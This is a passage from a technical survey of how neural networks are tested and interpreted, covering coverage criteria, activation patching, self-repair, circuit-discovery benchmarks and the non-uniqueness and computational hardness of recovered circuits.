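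When a coverage score has reached its maximum, recording how often the tests cover each obligation can still help distinguish test sets. In the adversarial experiment, value-value coverage was 100 percent with or without adversarial images, but including them raised the average number of image pairs covering each obligation from about 35,000 to 44,000.

### Objections to coverage scores

Criticism of these scores began soon after they appeared. Sekhon observed faulty behaviour on inputs beyond those needed for 100 percent neuron coverage. Li and colleagues argued in 2019 that structural coverage criteria for neural networks could be misleading, and Harel-Canada and colleagues asked in 2020 whether neuron coverage is a meaningful measure. Ren and colleagues place both papers in a body of critical work that found problems including too little correlation between some criteria and network quality.

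*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) adds that a test set that activates all of a network's neurons may simply resemble the training data and share its biases, because the neurons reflect what the network learned from that data. This objection would apply even to a better score. If the training images contain no pedestrians at night, the network may have no neuron that responds to them, so leaving them out of the test set won't lower the score. MC/DC also misses conditions that programmers forgot to include, but checking the code against its requirements can reveal them. An image classifier often has no requirements beyond its labelled examples.

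Defenders of coverage responded mainly with new criteria. *Neural coverage*, or NLC, measures how much the neurons in each layer vary, separately and together, over the whole test set. *Causal coverage* counts the connections between neurons where the test data show a statistical dependence. Ren and colleagues included both in the 2026 study to see whether they avoid the problems of the older criteria.

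### Coverage of language models

The study uses seven criteria: neuron, multisection, boundary, strong activation, neural and causal coverage, and a variant of neural coverage called NLC+. Different thresholds for the first two bring the total to 11 settings. The main results are for three transformers, BERT (110 million parameters), T5 (220 million) and Llama-2 (7 billion). The tasks are to classify news by topic, judge the sentiment of reviews, recognize equivalent questions and decide whether one sentence follows from another, plus two generation tasks, translation and summarization.

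Ren and colleagues did not include any of the four MC/DC criteria in their study. They left out sign-sign coverage because of the computation it requires, which grows with the number of pairs of tests and with the square of the number of neurons. Each of their sets of 5,000 texts would have required about 12.5 million comparisons. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence about sign-sign coverage, since they come from simpler criteria that use the same activations.

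A transformer also has no obvious list of neurons. Sekhon had objected that Sun and colleagues' criteria assume fully connected networks and don't extend to attention. Ren and colleagues count the outputs of each attention and feed-forward block as neurons, and average each one over the tokens in a text. This makes the calculation manageable. But a neuron that responds strongly to one word in a long text may have a low average, so the score can miss the response an auditor is looking for.

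The most informative experiment tests whether coverage rises when a test set includes inputs that cause errors. Ren and colleagues started with 5,000 texts that the model classified correctly, then added 5,000 adversarial versions, made by altering letters or words until the prediction changed. In one example, misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" made the model treat two different questions as equivalent.

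Coverage rose for nearly all the criteria. For Llama-2, adding one set of adversarial texts raised boundary coverage from 45.0 to 67.5 percent. On its own, this increase doesn't show that boundary coverage is good at detecting errors, because harmless changes might raise it too. Usman and colleagues' adversarial experiment has the same limitation, because it didn't test harmless changes.

Ren and colleagues made that comparison by adding 5,000 texts with similar changes that left the prediction correct, such as "Htow" for "How". The table gives the rise in coverage, in percentage points, for models of Llama-2's type:

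| Criterion | Harmless changes | Changes that caused errors |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| Multisection coverage, 100 sections | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Boundary coverage | 21.6 | 22.1 |
| Strong activation coverage | 21.8 | 22.6 |
| Causal coverage | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Almost all of the rise in boundary coverage comes from adding unusual spellings and words, whether or not they cause an error. Those that cause errors raise coverage only slightly more. Averaged over all settings and model types, the extra rise is 0.32 percentage points in the paper's summary, 0.28 in another passage, and about 0.23 in the published table.

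However, 16 of the 26 comparisons that Ren and colleagues could test statistically showed a significantly larger rise for the adversarial texts, so the difference isn't pure chance. In the Llama-2 group, neuron coverage with a high threshold rose twice as much for errors as for harmless changes, though the two rises were nearly equal in the other groups. A signal this weak may help a search that uses it thousands of times, which is consistent with the gain from combining three criteria. But it is too weak for a tester to conclude from a higher score that a test set contains more errors.

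Neural coverage did worse. Adding adversarial texts lowered it for all three models, because new texts that resemble the existing ones reduce the average variation. NLC+ avoids this by ignoring texts that would lower the score, but the result then depends on the order in which the tool processes the texts.

Coverage was much better at measuring variety. Ren and colleagues compared a set of 5,000 different texts with two sets made of slightly altered copies of a small sample, one the same size as the original set and one larger. The scores ranked the three sets as expected in 26 of 33 cases for classification and 18 of 22 for generation. They also compared 2,500 texts from one class, 5,000 from the same class, and 5,000 split evenly between two classes. The scores ranked these as expected in 30 of 33 cases.

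Boundary, strong activation and causal coverage got all of these rankings right. Most failures came from neural coverage and NLC+, or from low thresholds that gave nearly every set a score close to 100 percent.

These comparisons were easy, since counting the original texts or the labels would have produced the same rankings. Coverage could still help a team choose a varied sample of unlabelled data for people to label, as Ren and colleagues suggest. But a varied test set doesn't necessarily expose errors, and the experiment with harmless changes shows how weak the connection can be.

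The results were similar for all three models, but the largest has only 7 billion parameters and dates from 2023. The attacks are also simple changes to spelling and wording. Ren and colleagues leave *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a model's input, to future work, noting that such attacks are deliberate and meaningful, unlike the noise-like changes in their experiments. The small difference they found between errors and noise may therefore not hold for prompt injection or for jailbreak prompts, which try to get a model to break its safety rules.

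### Showing what the output depends on

A criterion could be poor at finding errors and still reveal how a network works. Sun and colleagues say their criteria are the first to capture causal relations inside a network. Those relations would be more useful than a list of adversarial examples to an auditor who wants to know which internal conditions matter.

Sign-sign coverage doesn't establish such relations, even between adjacent layers. In the example with a, b and d, the tests cover the pair of a and d although b caused the switch. A tester could reduce this problem by also limiting how much the other neurons' values may change, but would then have to choose the limits and would find fewer pairs.

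The criterion also measures effects only on the next layer. If all the outgoing weights of d are zero, no change in d can affect the output, yet tests can still cover every obligation in which d is the decision. Ordinary MC/DC has the same weakness when a programmer splits up an expression. Unlike observable MC/DC, none of the four neuron criteria requires the effect to reach an output.

Causal coverage tries to measure dependence more directly. For each connection between two neurons in selected layers, it looks for a statistical relationship in the test data after reducing the influence of other neurons that might explain it. With 5,000 ordinary texts, it recovered only 1.7 percent of the connections in Llama-2 and 2.7 percent in BERT. The score doesn't show why the rest are missing. The texts may not have exercised them, or their effects may be too small for the statistical test to detect.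 Even a recovered connection doesn't show that either neuron affects the model's answer.

Another approach replaces single neurons with patterns learned from data. Berthier and colleagues describe a version that reduces each layer's activations to a few directions and divides each direction into intervals. One criterion requires the tests to reach every interval, and a stricter one also covers which intervals occur together in successive layers. This avoids treating every neuron as a separate condition, but the user chooses how many directions and intervals to use. Finding two intervals together also doesn't show that one led to the other, because a third property of the input might have produced both.

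All these methods compare runs on different inputs, and changing an input usually changes many neurons at once. To isolate one neuron's effect, a researcher has to change its value during a run while controlling the others.

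## Testing dependence by changing internal values

A coverage tool needs two inputs that differ in the right way, and natural inputs rarely do. Researchers can avoid searching for such a pair by running a network twice on the same input and overwriting one internal value in the second run. Everything the network computed before that point stays the same, so any difference in the output comes from the overwritten value. Whalen and colleagues use the same operation to define observability in software.

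### Activation patching

*Activation patching* takes the new value from a run on a different input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome":

1. Choose a second prompt that differs only in the fact of interest, such as "The Louvre is in".
2. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
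3. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt, but replace one activation with the saved one. Let the rest of the model compute as usual.
4. Compare the scores for "Rome" and "Paris" with those from the unaltered run.
5. Repeat for every activation of interest.

If the patch moves the answer towards "Paris", the activation carried information about the landmark. Parts of the model that respond only to the language of the prompt should have similar values in both runs, so patching them changes little.

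The usual measure of change is the difference between two *logits*, the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them to probabilities. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logits because the contributions of different components roughly add up. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

The earlier two-neuron network, with h1 = ReLU(x), h2 = ReLU(x − 1) and y = h1 − 2h2, shows what patching adds to coverage. The decision "y above 0.25" is true at x = 0.5 and false at x = 2. Only h2 switches on between these inputs, but h1 also rises from 0.5 to 2, so a coverage tool can't tell which of them changed the decision. Patching can:

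| Run | h1 | h2 | y | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | true |
| x = 0.5, with h1 from x = 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | true |
| x = 0.5, with h2 from x = 2 | 0.5 | 1 | −1.5 | false |
| x = 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | false |

Of the two changes, only the one in h2 is enough to make the decision false. Patching h2 also removes the ambiguity in "turn h2 on", because the value comes from the saved run. But this finding about h2 holds only for this pair of inputs. Between x = 0.2 and x = 1.5, the decision goes from false to true, and patching shows that h1 is responsible.

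### Corrupting a clean run and restoring a corrupted one

Researchers call the run that shows the behaviour of interest *clean* and the other run *corrupted*. They can patch in either direction. *Noising* puts a corrupted value into the clean run to test whether the original value is necessary for the behaviour. *Denoising* puts a clean value into the corrupted run to test whether that value is sufficient to restore the behaviour.

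Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions can give different answers, and they use AND and OR to show why. In this table, T stands for a component's clean value and F for its corrupted value, and each procedure changes one component at a time:

| Procedure | Values of a and b | a OR b | a AND b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noising | TT, then FT and TF | true, true, true | true, false, false |
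| Denoising | FF, then TF and FT | false, true, true | false, false, false |

With OR, noising one component changes nothing, because the other stays clean and keeps the outcome true. Both components therefore look irrelevant, although the outcome depends only on them. Denoising identifies both. With AND, noising identifies both components and denoising identifies neither.

MC/DC explains the pattern. For a OR b, it requires FF, TF and FT, and denoising visits all three. Noising visits TT instead of FF, so the OR is true in every run. For a AND b, MC/DC requires TT, TF and FT. Noising visits all three, but denoising misses TT, so the AND is never true. A coverage tool would report the missing test. Patching experiments have no such check, so a researcher may mistake a masked component for an irrelevant one.

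Running both noising and denoising solves the problem for two components but not for longer decisions. In (a AND b) OR c, noising starts from TTT, where no single change affects the outcome. Denoising starts from FFF, where only changing c does. Neither procedure finds a or b. To show that a matters, a researcher has to compare TTF with FTF, which means keeping b clean while corrupting c. For n components, there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways to set the others while testing one, and these two procedures try only two of them.

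Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that tests based on "what if this had been different?" don't properly capture several causes that are each sufficient for the same effect. Researchers can therefore miss some of the causes.

### AND, OR and additive gates in a language model

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sorts a model's connections into gates by the difference between the two directions. Besides AND and OR, it defines an *additive* gate, in which each input contributes its own amount. It builds all three from ReLU. In the table, s is the sum of the two inputs, and removing an input sets it to zero. Each input is 1 when present, except the additive gate's second input, which is 1.5.

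| Gate | Formula | Both present | One present | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | ReLU(s − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 − ReLU(1 − s) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Additive | ReLU(s) | 2.5 | 1 or 1.5 | 0 |

Noising and denoising both find the inputs of an additive gate, because changing either input changes the output regardless of the other. Chen and colleagues therefore run both searches and classify a connection as AND if only noising finds it, as OR if only denoising finds it, and as additive if both do.

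They added this procedure to three existing circuit-finding methods. ACDC removes connections one by one and restores only those whose removal matters. EAP uses gradients to estimate the effect of each connection while all the others stay in place. EdgePruning learns which connections to keep. When these methods use only noising on an OR gate, EAP finds neither input, while ACDC and EdgePruning find one. ACDC leaves out the first input it tests because removing it changes nothing, then keeps the second because removing both changes the output. The search order therefore determines which input ACDC keeps.

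The main experiments used GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, on three tasks. In the best-known, *indirect object identification* (IOI), the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The other two test whether the model gives a war a plausible end year and whether it chooses a pronoun that agrees with its noun. For each task, Chen and colleagues extracted circuits with 100 to 5,000 connections.

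They measured *faithfulness*, how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's output, and *completeness*, how badly the model performs without the circuit. The combined search was about as faithful as noising, except with EAP, where it was clearly better. Removing the circuits it found hurt performance noticeably more than removing those found by noising, as expected if noising had missed the alternative inputs of OR gates.

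The combined search was also more repeatable. Chen and colleagues extracted 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted how many connections differed between them. For IOI circuits with 1,000 connections, noising circuits differed from one another more than combined circuits did, by an average of 4.7 more connections for EAP, 21.8 for ACDC and 89.6 for EdgePruning.

To check the gate labels, they removed one or two connections into the same component. Removing two did about as much damage as removing one for AND connections and much more for additive connections, which supports the labels. The evidence for OR connections is weaker, because they point out only that removing one has little effect, and the fact that noising had not found it already implied that.

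The labels also depend on the method. If the noising search keeps many more connections than the denoising search, some additive connections appear to be AND connections, so Chen and colleagues make the two circuits the same size. Even then, ACDC found roughly equal numbers of each type, while EdgePruning found mostly additive connections, so the proportions are not a fixed property of GPT-2. Additive gates contributed the most to the output in all these tests. This limits the comparison with MC/DC, because no single input to an additive gate settles the outcome and masks the others.

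The theory assumes that each gate connects directly to the output, so it doesn't cover cases such as (a AND b) OR c, where a second gate can hide the effect of the first. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) nevertheless uses the same combined procedure to find logically complete circuits.

### Later components that compensate

Some parts of language models contribute much more to the output after a researcher disables an earlier part, much as the right side of a short-circuit OR runs only when the left side is false. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) named this behaviour after the monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off.

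"The Hydra Effect" studied Chinchilla 7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, on 1,209 factual prompts. For each attention layer, it compared the layer's direct contribution to the leading answer's logit with how much that logit fell when the layer's output was replaced with outputs from other prompts. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, later parts of the model made up for about 70 percent of the lost contribution. Another attention layer sometimes contributed more after the replacement, and late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the leading answer's logit, lowered it less.

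Chinchilla 7B was trained without *dropout*, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training. Researchers had suspected that dropout caused such behaviour.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the effect for single *attention heads*, the units that make up an attention layer. If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, they count the other 0.3 as self-repair. Self-repair occurred in several model families on ordinary text, but the amount varied greatly from token to token.

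In Pythia-160M, a small research model, the neurons that compensated for one head also changed between prompts. No neuron was among the ten most important for this compensation on more than 16 percent of the tokens studied. GCC, by contrast, can compute a decision's masking table once and use it for every run.

A small effect from removing a component doesn't always mean that a backup has hidden its importance. Rushing and Nanda also describe *erasure*, in which a later component cancels part of an earlier one's contribution. Suppose the first component contributes 1. A backup contributes 0.7 only if the first is missing, while an erasing component always subtracts 70 percent of what the first contributes:

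| Components removed | Output with a backup | Output with erasure |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0.3 |
| first | 0.7 | 0 |
| second | 1 | 1 |
| both | 0 | 0 |

Removing the first component lowers the output by 0.3 in both cases. With a backup, the 0.3 drop hides a larger dependence, which appears when the researcher also removes the backup. With erasure, 0.3 is the first component's full effect on the output, and no other component has taken over its job.

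Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that many reported cases of self-repair reflect a relationship that exists before anyone removes anything. They asked four language models whether statements were true and identified one or two neurons in each that carried about half of the effect on the answer. They then varied the strength of this signal, λ, from 1 (its normal value) through 0 (halfway between the values for a true and a false statement) to −1 (the value for the opposite answer). A later component's contribution E closely followed a straight line:

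E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the component's contribution at λ = 0, and γ measures how strongly the component responds to the signal. If γ is negative, the component contributes more as the signal weakens, without any mechanism that detects damage. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted most of the variation at strengths Ahmad and colleagues had held back.

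This is good evidence against an on/off switch in the tested components. But the experiment covered only one task and components whose effects on truth-related words were easy to read, so the proportions may not apply elsewhere.

In GPT-2's IOI circuit, a dependence can be missed even though the response is gradual. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three heads that normally copy the correct name to the answer. The logit difference between the right and wrong names fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing all 11 heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. The backups were already active in the intact model, as the straight-line account predicts, but testing heads one at a time still underestimates their effect as a group.

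Gong and colleagues find such backups by measuring each head's effect in the intact model and again after removing the main heads, then ranking heads by how much the effect grows. In a OR b, this corresponds to setting a to false and then comparing b true with b false, which is the independence pair for b. The method ranked a known backup above another randomly chosen head 94 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for removing heads one at a time and 50 percent for guessing.

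A researcher using this method has to know the main heads in advance. Removing other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage lowered the score to 40 percent. For a wider range of behaviours, the ranking agreed with a direct test of compensation in 11 of 12 cases, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) reports a more extreme case in models trained to reverse or sort sequences. Removing a group of early components together did 14 times the damage that their individual results predicted. But *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports finding almost nothing in any of four models that could replace the circuit for recognizing living things after the whole circuit was removed. The paper notes that a backup spread over many connections could still exist. An auditor therefore can't assume that every circuit has a backup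 or that none does.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that a patching score combines a component's own effect with its interactions with other components. In the IOI circuit, this hides some components and exaggerates the importance of others.

### States that no input produces

Overwriting a value can put a network into a state that no input can produce. In the two-neuron example, one patched run had h1 = 0.5 and h2 = 1. This combination is impossible without patching, because h2 is 1 only when x is 2, and h1 is then 2. The combination in the other patched run, h1 = 2 and h2 = 0, is also impossible without patching.

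Software has the same problem. If a condition checks that a divisor isn't zero, forcing that condition to true can cause a division by zero that no real run would perform. The resulting crash wouldn't show a fault in the program.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network where changing internal values leads to a wrong conclusion. The network assigns an input to class A if the sum of three ReLU neurons is positive. Natural class A inputs activate the first or second neuron, and class B inputs activate none. When the researchers add the average difference between the classes to a class B input, the network changes its answer to A, so they seem to have found the mechanism it uses. But for one of the two class B inputs, the change comes entirely from the third neuron, which no natural input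 activates.

An impossible state can also be harmless if it differs from natural ones only in ways that don't affect later layers. Whether it matters depends on the claim being tested. An experiment can correctly show that a group of layers' output doesn't depend on a value while misrepresenting what happens inside those layers.

The most common reply to the objection is to choose more realistic replacement values. Setting an activation to zero is the simplest intervention, but zero has no special meaning for most components. Suppose a neuron has the value 3 for a true statement and 1 for the matching false one. On the scale Ahmad and colleagues use, these values have strengths of 1 and −1, and zero has a strength of −2. Setting the neuron to zero therefore pushes it beyond the value for "false" instead of removing its signal. Replacing the activation with its average over a dataset avoids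 this on average, but not for every prompt.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), which introduced ACDC, describes the alternative of copying a value from a run on another input, so that a component receives only values it can actually have. Researchers call this *resample ablation* when they want to remove information, and an *interchange intervention* when they want to replace one specific fact with another.

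An interchange intervention can also target a variable that is spread over many neurons. The researcher converts the activations h into new coordinates z = A(h), some of which represent the variable. For a chosen selection D of these coordinates, the patched activations are:

```
A⁻¹( coordinates in D from the source run
     + all other coordinates from the target run )
```

Researchers can train A so that these patches change the output as a hypothesis predicts.

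Realistic values can form an unrealistic combination, as in the two-neuron example, where 0.5 and 1 both come from real runs. Grant and colleagues prove that the problem is general. If the natural states fill a circle of radius r, a patch can combine a point on its right edge with a point on its top edge and land r√2 from the centre, outside the circle. Every combination is natural only when the natural states fill a box aligned with the coordinates.

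Resampling also leaves some side effects in place. Layer normalization divides activations by their overall size, so removing one component can amplify all the others. Rushing and Nanda examined one head on the tokens where it contributed most, and found this amplification on all of them when they set the head to zero and on 91 percent when they resampled it. They estimate very roughly that normalization compensates for about 30 percent of a head's direct effect, so part of the measured self-repair is a product of the experiment.

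Researchers can check for unnatural states. *reward-lens* (2026) describes a tool that records a component's normal range and flags patched values far outside it. Because it checks each component separately, it wouldn't flag the impossible pair of 0.5 and 1. Grant and colleagues train A with a penalty that keeps patched states close to natural ones. On artificial data, the penalty reduced the distance between the two distributions from 0.032 to 0.007 without reducing accuracy, but they warn that even a small distance doesn't rule out a hidden pathway.

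### What each kind of test can show

An intervention can separate causes that always change together. No test input can change h2 in the two-neuron network from 0 to 1 while h1 stays at 0.5, so coverage alone can't measure the effect of h2. An intervention can also measure the effect on the final output, whereas sign-sign coverage checks only the next layer. In Sun and colleagues' example with neurons a, b and d, an intervention would show that b caused the change that coverage attributes to a.

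Coverage has the advantage of recording only states that real inputs produced, so if a test turns a neuron on, the neuron can turn on in use. A patch may reveal an effect that no input would trigger. Coverage also gives the tester a list of what the tests haven't exercised, while a patching result applies only to the prompts and replacement values in the experiment. An auditor could combine the two methods, first finding a dependence with an intervention and then looking for natural inputs that exercise it.

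### How well current methods find circuits

Researchers who search for whole circuits can score their results on the shared benchmark introduced in *MIB* (2025). *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition based on this benchmark that scored faithfulness over a range of circuit sizes. Combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well.

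Completeness is harder to score. According to *MIB*, there is no practical way to calculate it unless researchers already know which components matter. Some researchers remove the circuit and measure how badly the model performs, but removing only part of a circuit can also ruin performance, so a large drop doesn't show that they have found the whole circuit.

The IOI circuit allows a more direct check because researchers have already mapped it by hand. *CircuitKIT* (2026) compares the output of six algorithms with that map. Three versions of EAP gave these results, where 1 is the best possible score:

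| Algorithm | Behaviour recovered by patching | Faithfulness with everything else set to zero | Share of known heads found |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.000 | 0.883 | 0.600 |
| EAP-IG | 1.000 | 0.698 | 0.600 |
| EAP-GP | 1.000 | 0.217 | 0.667 |

All three versions have a perfect patching score but miss at least a third of the known heads. The version that found the most heads did worst on the other measure of faithfulness, so you can't tell from either score how much of the known circuit a method has found. ACDC did poorly in this test and took at least 24 times as long, partly because the comparison required its circuits to be a fixed size.

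The documented circuit, which was mapped by hand, isn't a perfect standard either. Gong and colleagues tested how well different circuits reproduce the model's response to losing its three main heads. The documented circuit was off by 0.30, while a circuit made of those three heads and the eight that their method ranked highest was off by 0.24.

Faithfulness scores also depend on the details of the intervention. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that small, reasonable changes to the procedure often change the same circuit's score significantly. Comparing a circuit with random ones is easier, but it is a weak test. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), all 75 circuits beat 100 random sets of connections of the same size.

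*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) tests whether the more faithful of two equally large circuits also performs better on new examples. It doesn't in a meaningful share of pairs. For one search method, with zeros as the replacement values, the more faithful circuit in these misranked pairs performed worse by an average of 11.75 percentage points. The average loss over all pairs would be smaller, since it would include pairs in which the more faithful circuit did perform better.

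## Whether a recovered structure is the network's own

A circuit can reproduce a network's output, and even respond correctly to interventions, without being the only circuit that does. This casts doubt on any structure that an auditor recovers from a trained network:

1. A tester can check a decision recovered from a compiled program against the source code.
2. A trained network has no source code.
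3. An auditor can therefore check a recovered structure only against the network's behaviour.
4. Several different structures can match the same behaviour.
5. Passing the check therefore doesn't show that a structure is the network's own.

The nested ifs discussed earlier and the single `if` contain different decisions only because people agreed that certification would rely on the source code as written. Trained networks have no such agreed text. Their weights describe the computation completely but don't divide it into conditions and decisions. Networks compiled from programs, such as those made with Tracr, are an exception because the source program can serve as that text.

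The argument is too pessimistic if "behaviour" means only outputs, because a researcher can also overwrite internal values. Two structures that predict all the same outputs may predict different effects from such an intervention. But interventions don't remove all the ambiguity, because their results depend on which variables the researcher chooses.

### One system, two sets of variables

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give an example with four true-or-false inputs, A1 to A4. Here are two descriptions of it:

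```
Description 1            Description 2
B1 = (A1 equals A2)      D1 = (A1 equals A2)
B2 = (A3 equals A4)      D2 = ((A1 equals A2) equals (A3 equals A4))
C  = (B1 equals B2)      C  = D2
```

The output C is the same in both. Each description also translates exactly into the other, because B1 is D1 and B2 is (D1 equals D2). Suppose the first three inputs are true and the last is false:

| Run | First variable | Second variable | Output |
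|---|---|---|---|
| Description 1 | B1 true | B2 false | false |
| Description 1, B1 forced to false | B1 false | B2 false | true |
| Description 2 | D1 true | D2 false | false |
| Description 2, D1 forced to false | D1 false | D2 false | false |

The comparison of A1 with A2 affects the output in the first description but not in the second. The two results are consistent because changing D1 while holding D2 fixed is the same as changing B1 and B2 together.

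MC/DC has the same dependence on the choice of variables, but in software the source code supplies the list.

### Many circuits in one network

A network can also contain several sufficient circuits even when everyone agrees on its components. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes a toy network with two inputs, x1 and x2, and six components. Its output is the XOR of all six, which is true if an odd number of them are true.

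| Component | Value |
|---|---|
| v1 | x2 |
| v2 and v3 | x1 |
| v4 and v5 | x1 XOR x2 |
| v6 | always false |

The duplicates cancel out, so the output always equals x2. If removing a component means setting it to false, 16 of the 64 possible subsets of components give the correct output for every input. Five of these contain no smaller working subset. One is v1 alone, which copies x2. The other four combine v2 or v3 with v4 or v5 to compute x1 XOR (x1 XOR x2) without using v1.

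Méloux and colleagues asked in 2025 whether trained networks have the same problem. They trained small networks on true-or-false functions and used two strategies to list every valid explanation. One strategy finds a circuit and then interprets it, and the other proposes an algorithm and then looks for it in the network. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, they found multiple circuits that made no errors, multiple interpretations of each circuit, and multiple algorithms that matched the same network under interventions. The number of explanations grew dramatically with network size.

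Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied uniqueness in pretrained language models. The questions require two steps, such as going from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their values with those from a run on the first step alone. This often made the model prefer the intermediate answer, "France", to the correct one. Replacing 12 random neurons never did. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group:

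| Model | Questions where all 12 neurons changed the answer | Of these, questions where two subsets with no neuron in common each changed it | Neurons in the smallest such subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 3 | 1 to 6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 7 | 1 to 8 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 | 1 to 7 |

Separate subsets don't necessarily mean separate mechanisms. The neurons' effects were roughly additive, so if their total effect is more than twice what is needed to change the answer, each half of the group may be enough. This would also explain why separate subsets existed for 13 of the 15 questions where the correct answer had a small lead, but for only 4 of the 13 where it had a large one. Yavuz chose the cutoff between small and large leads after seeing one model's results, and so calls this pattern exploratory. The separate subsets were also identified by comparing the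 two answers' scores, without checking what the model would write.

### Matching an algorithm to an untrained network

The ambiguity becomes extreme when researchers look for variables that are spread over many neurons. They use the interchange interventions described earlier, which convert activations into new coordinates before swapping them. If the output changes as an algorithm predicts, they conclude that the network implements the algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this test is empty if the conversion can be any reversible function. A conversion that passes the test then exists for every algorithm that solves the task, under five assumptions:

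- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs give different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has suitable neurons for each step of the algorithm, in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the activations identify the input, so a complex enough conversion can compute what the algorithm would do and set activations that produce that answer. The researcher then credits the network with a computation that the conversion performed. Sutter and colleagues compare this to extreme overfitting.

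They also tried to learn such conversions in practice. Their first task is to decide, given four short lists of numbers, whether the first two match if and only if the last two do. A small network with random weights can't do this, but a complex conversion made its responses match an algorithm for the task in more than 80 percent of interventions.

The second task was indirect object identification, the name-completion task used in the patching experiments. The networks were Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The proposed algorithm checks the order in which the names appear and chooses one. Complex conversions matched it perfectly to untrained models of every size. They also matched it to trained models with 31 million and 70 million parameters, which never learned the task. These experiments go beyond the theorem, which assumes a network that solves the task.

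The theorem doesn't guarantee that a conversion is easy to find. One of the three algorithms for the number-matching task reached only about 50 percent with every type of conversion. Sutter and colleagues think their most complex type was still too simple.

### Restricting the conversion

One reply is to allow only simple conversions, and the results of Sutter and colleagues partly support this. As the 410-million-parameter model learned the name task, the score with linear conversions rose roughly in step with its accuracy, while the most complex conversion gave nearly perfect scores throughout. But Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. Requiring linearity assumes that networks store information linearly, and the researchers cite evidence that some don't always do so.

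*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear conversions can also mislead, because some of them link causally unrelated features to imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. In one of its tasks, the subject's gender appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Plain rotations, a more restricted type of linear conversion, failed to find meaningful variables in tasks that needed a more flexible conversion.

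Another restriction gives each variable its own block of coordinates. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that without it, exact agreement under interventions doesn't show where the network represents each variable.

The problem is older than neural networks. According to Geiger and colleagues, philosophers once proposed that a physical system performs a computation if its states can be mapped to the computation's states. Critics argued that this made it trivial to claim that a system performs a computation, and later accounts added requirements about the system's parts and their causal relations. Geiger and colleagues think generalization and prediction are the best way to explore which mappings to allow.

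### Testing predictions on new cases

A conversion that has memorized its training cases should fail on different ones. Sutter and colleagues' conversions scored low on names that hadn't appeared in training, but they worked on new sentences with familiar names. Testing on new cases is a useful check, but an auditor has to decide which differences between old and new cases matter.

An explanation can pass such a test and still be wrong. In another experiment, Yavuz studied 12 neurons in a small model that answered questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the correct answer's lead by 27 percent, and by 24 percent on ten new questions. Zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. These results are consistent with a circuit for knowledge of capitals. However, replacing the 12 neurons' values with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing. The neurons had nearly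 the same values for every question, so the experiment gave no evidence that they carried information about a particular city.

The new questions repeated the same intervention, so they didn't expose the mistake. Copying values from other questions exposed it because the two explanations predicted different results for that test. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* adds that a yes-or-no definition of a match makes partly correct explanations hard to assess, and suggests measuring the distance between computations instead.

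### Looking for the smallest circuit

If we choose the shortest explanation in the toy network, we get v1, but a search that removes one component at a time can miss it. The search stops at the circuit {v1, v2, v3} because removing any single component changes the output, even though removing v2 and v3 together would leave a working circuit.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, prove that the difficulty is general. They study multi-layer perceptrons, networks made of simple layers like those described at the start, which also form part of transformers:

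| Problem | Result |
|---|---|
| Is there a circuit of at most a given size that gives the network's output for one input? | NP-complete |
| Is there one that does so for every input? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which is believed to be harder |
| How many circuits work for one input? | #P-complete |
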